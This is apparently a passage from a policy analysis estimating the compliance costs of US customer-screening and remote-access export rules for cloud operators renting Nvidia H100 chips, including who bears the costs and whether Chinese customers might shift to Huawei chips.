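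Even at the banks' highest figure, the checks would cost little relative to a large tenant's rent. A tenant with 758 H100s would pay about $10.6 million a year at $1.60 per chip per hour. Four checks a year at $4,500 each would cost $18,000, or less than 0.2 percent of the rent. The same check would make no sense for a customer who pays $50 a month, so the total cost depends heavily on the minimum customer size at which checks are required.

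Delay could cost more than the checks. If 1,000 H100s stood idle for 31 days while an operator investigated a new tenant, the lost rent would be about $1.2 million. The operator could avoid most of this loss by starting the investigation before the chips arrived.

None of these figures covers a job log, which would probably cost least where the operator already runs the scheduler. In a joint letter published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), trade groups said that providers do not readily have access even to the information needed for the training reports in the 2024 proposal. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that the proposal also covered services in which the provider only keeps a machine available.

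Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists the compliance work for the remote access rule but does not estimate its cost. The firm advises companies to estimate how much revenue they could lose. For an operator with large Chinese tenants, that loss could easily exceed the cost of the compliance work, since one tenant with 1,000 H100s pays about $14 million a year.

### Who pays, and whether buyers will leave

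The supplier pays to collect evidence, the operator pays to investigate customers, and the customers pay to produce documents. Operators will try to pass their costs on through higher rents, which is easier if their competitors also use American chips and face the same rules.

Small providers are at a disadvantage because much of the cost is fixed. A $1 million setup cost would equal about 7 percent of annual revenue for a provider renting out 1,000 H100s at $1.60 an hour each, but only 0.07 percent for a provider renting out 100,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended revising or rescinding the 2021 executive order behind the identity checks, partly because of the burden on small businesses. Shared screening services and standard forms would reduce the gap, and a small provider with only three tenants could hire an outside investigator instead of building a system.

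Critics of the 2024 proposal expected customers to leave American cloud companies for foreign ones. The remote access rule gives customers less reason to do so because it also covers American chips in foreign data centers. A customer that moved from Oracle's site in Malaysia to a local competitor's would face the same questions if both used Nvidia chips. Since section 744.24 does not cover data centers inside the United States, the rule could push some Chinese customers to use those instead, unless Congress closes that option.

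A provider would need chips outside US control to escape the rule. Huawei's Ascend chips are the most obvious alternative, but developers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Inference is easier to move than training, and Chinese companies have already begun using domestic chips for it.

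So far, Nvidia's sellers appear to have more bargaining power than providers. They have reportedly refused to sell to providers that rent even a small share of their capacity to Chinese clients, which makes sense only if they expect to find other buyers. But these reports cover only a few weeks, when demand for Nvidia's chips is very strong. A provider that already owns thousands of Nvidia chips is unlikely to replace them because of new paperwork, but one planning a data center for 2028 can weigh the cost of monitoring and the risk of losing its supply against whatever Huawei offers by then.
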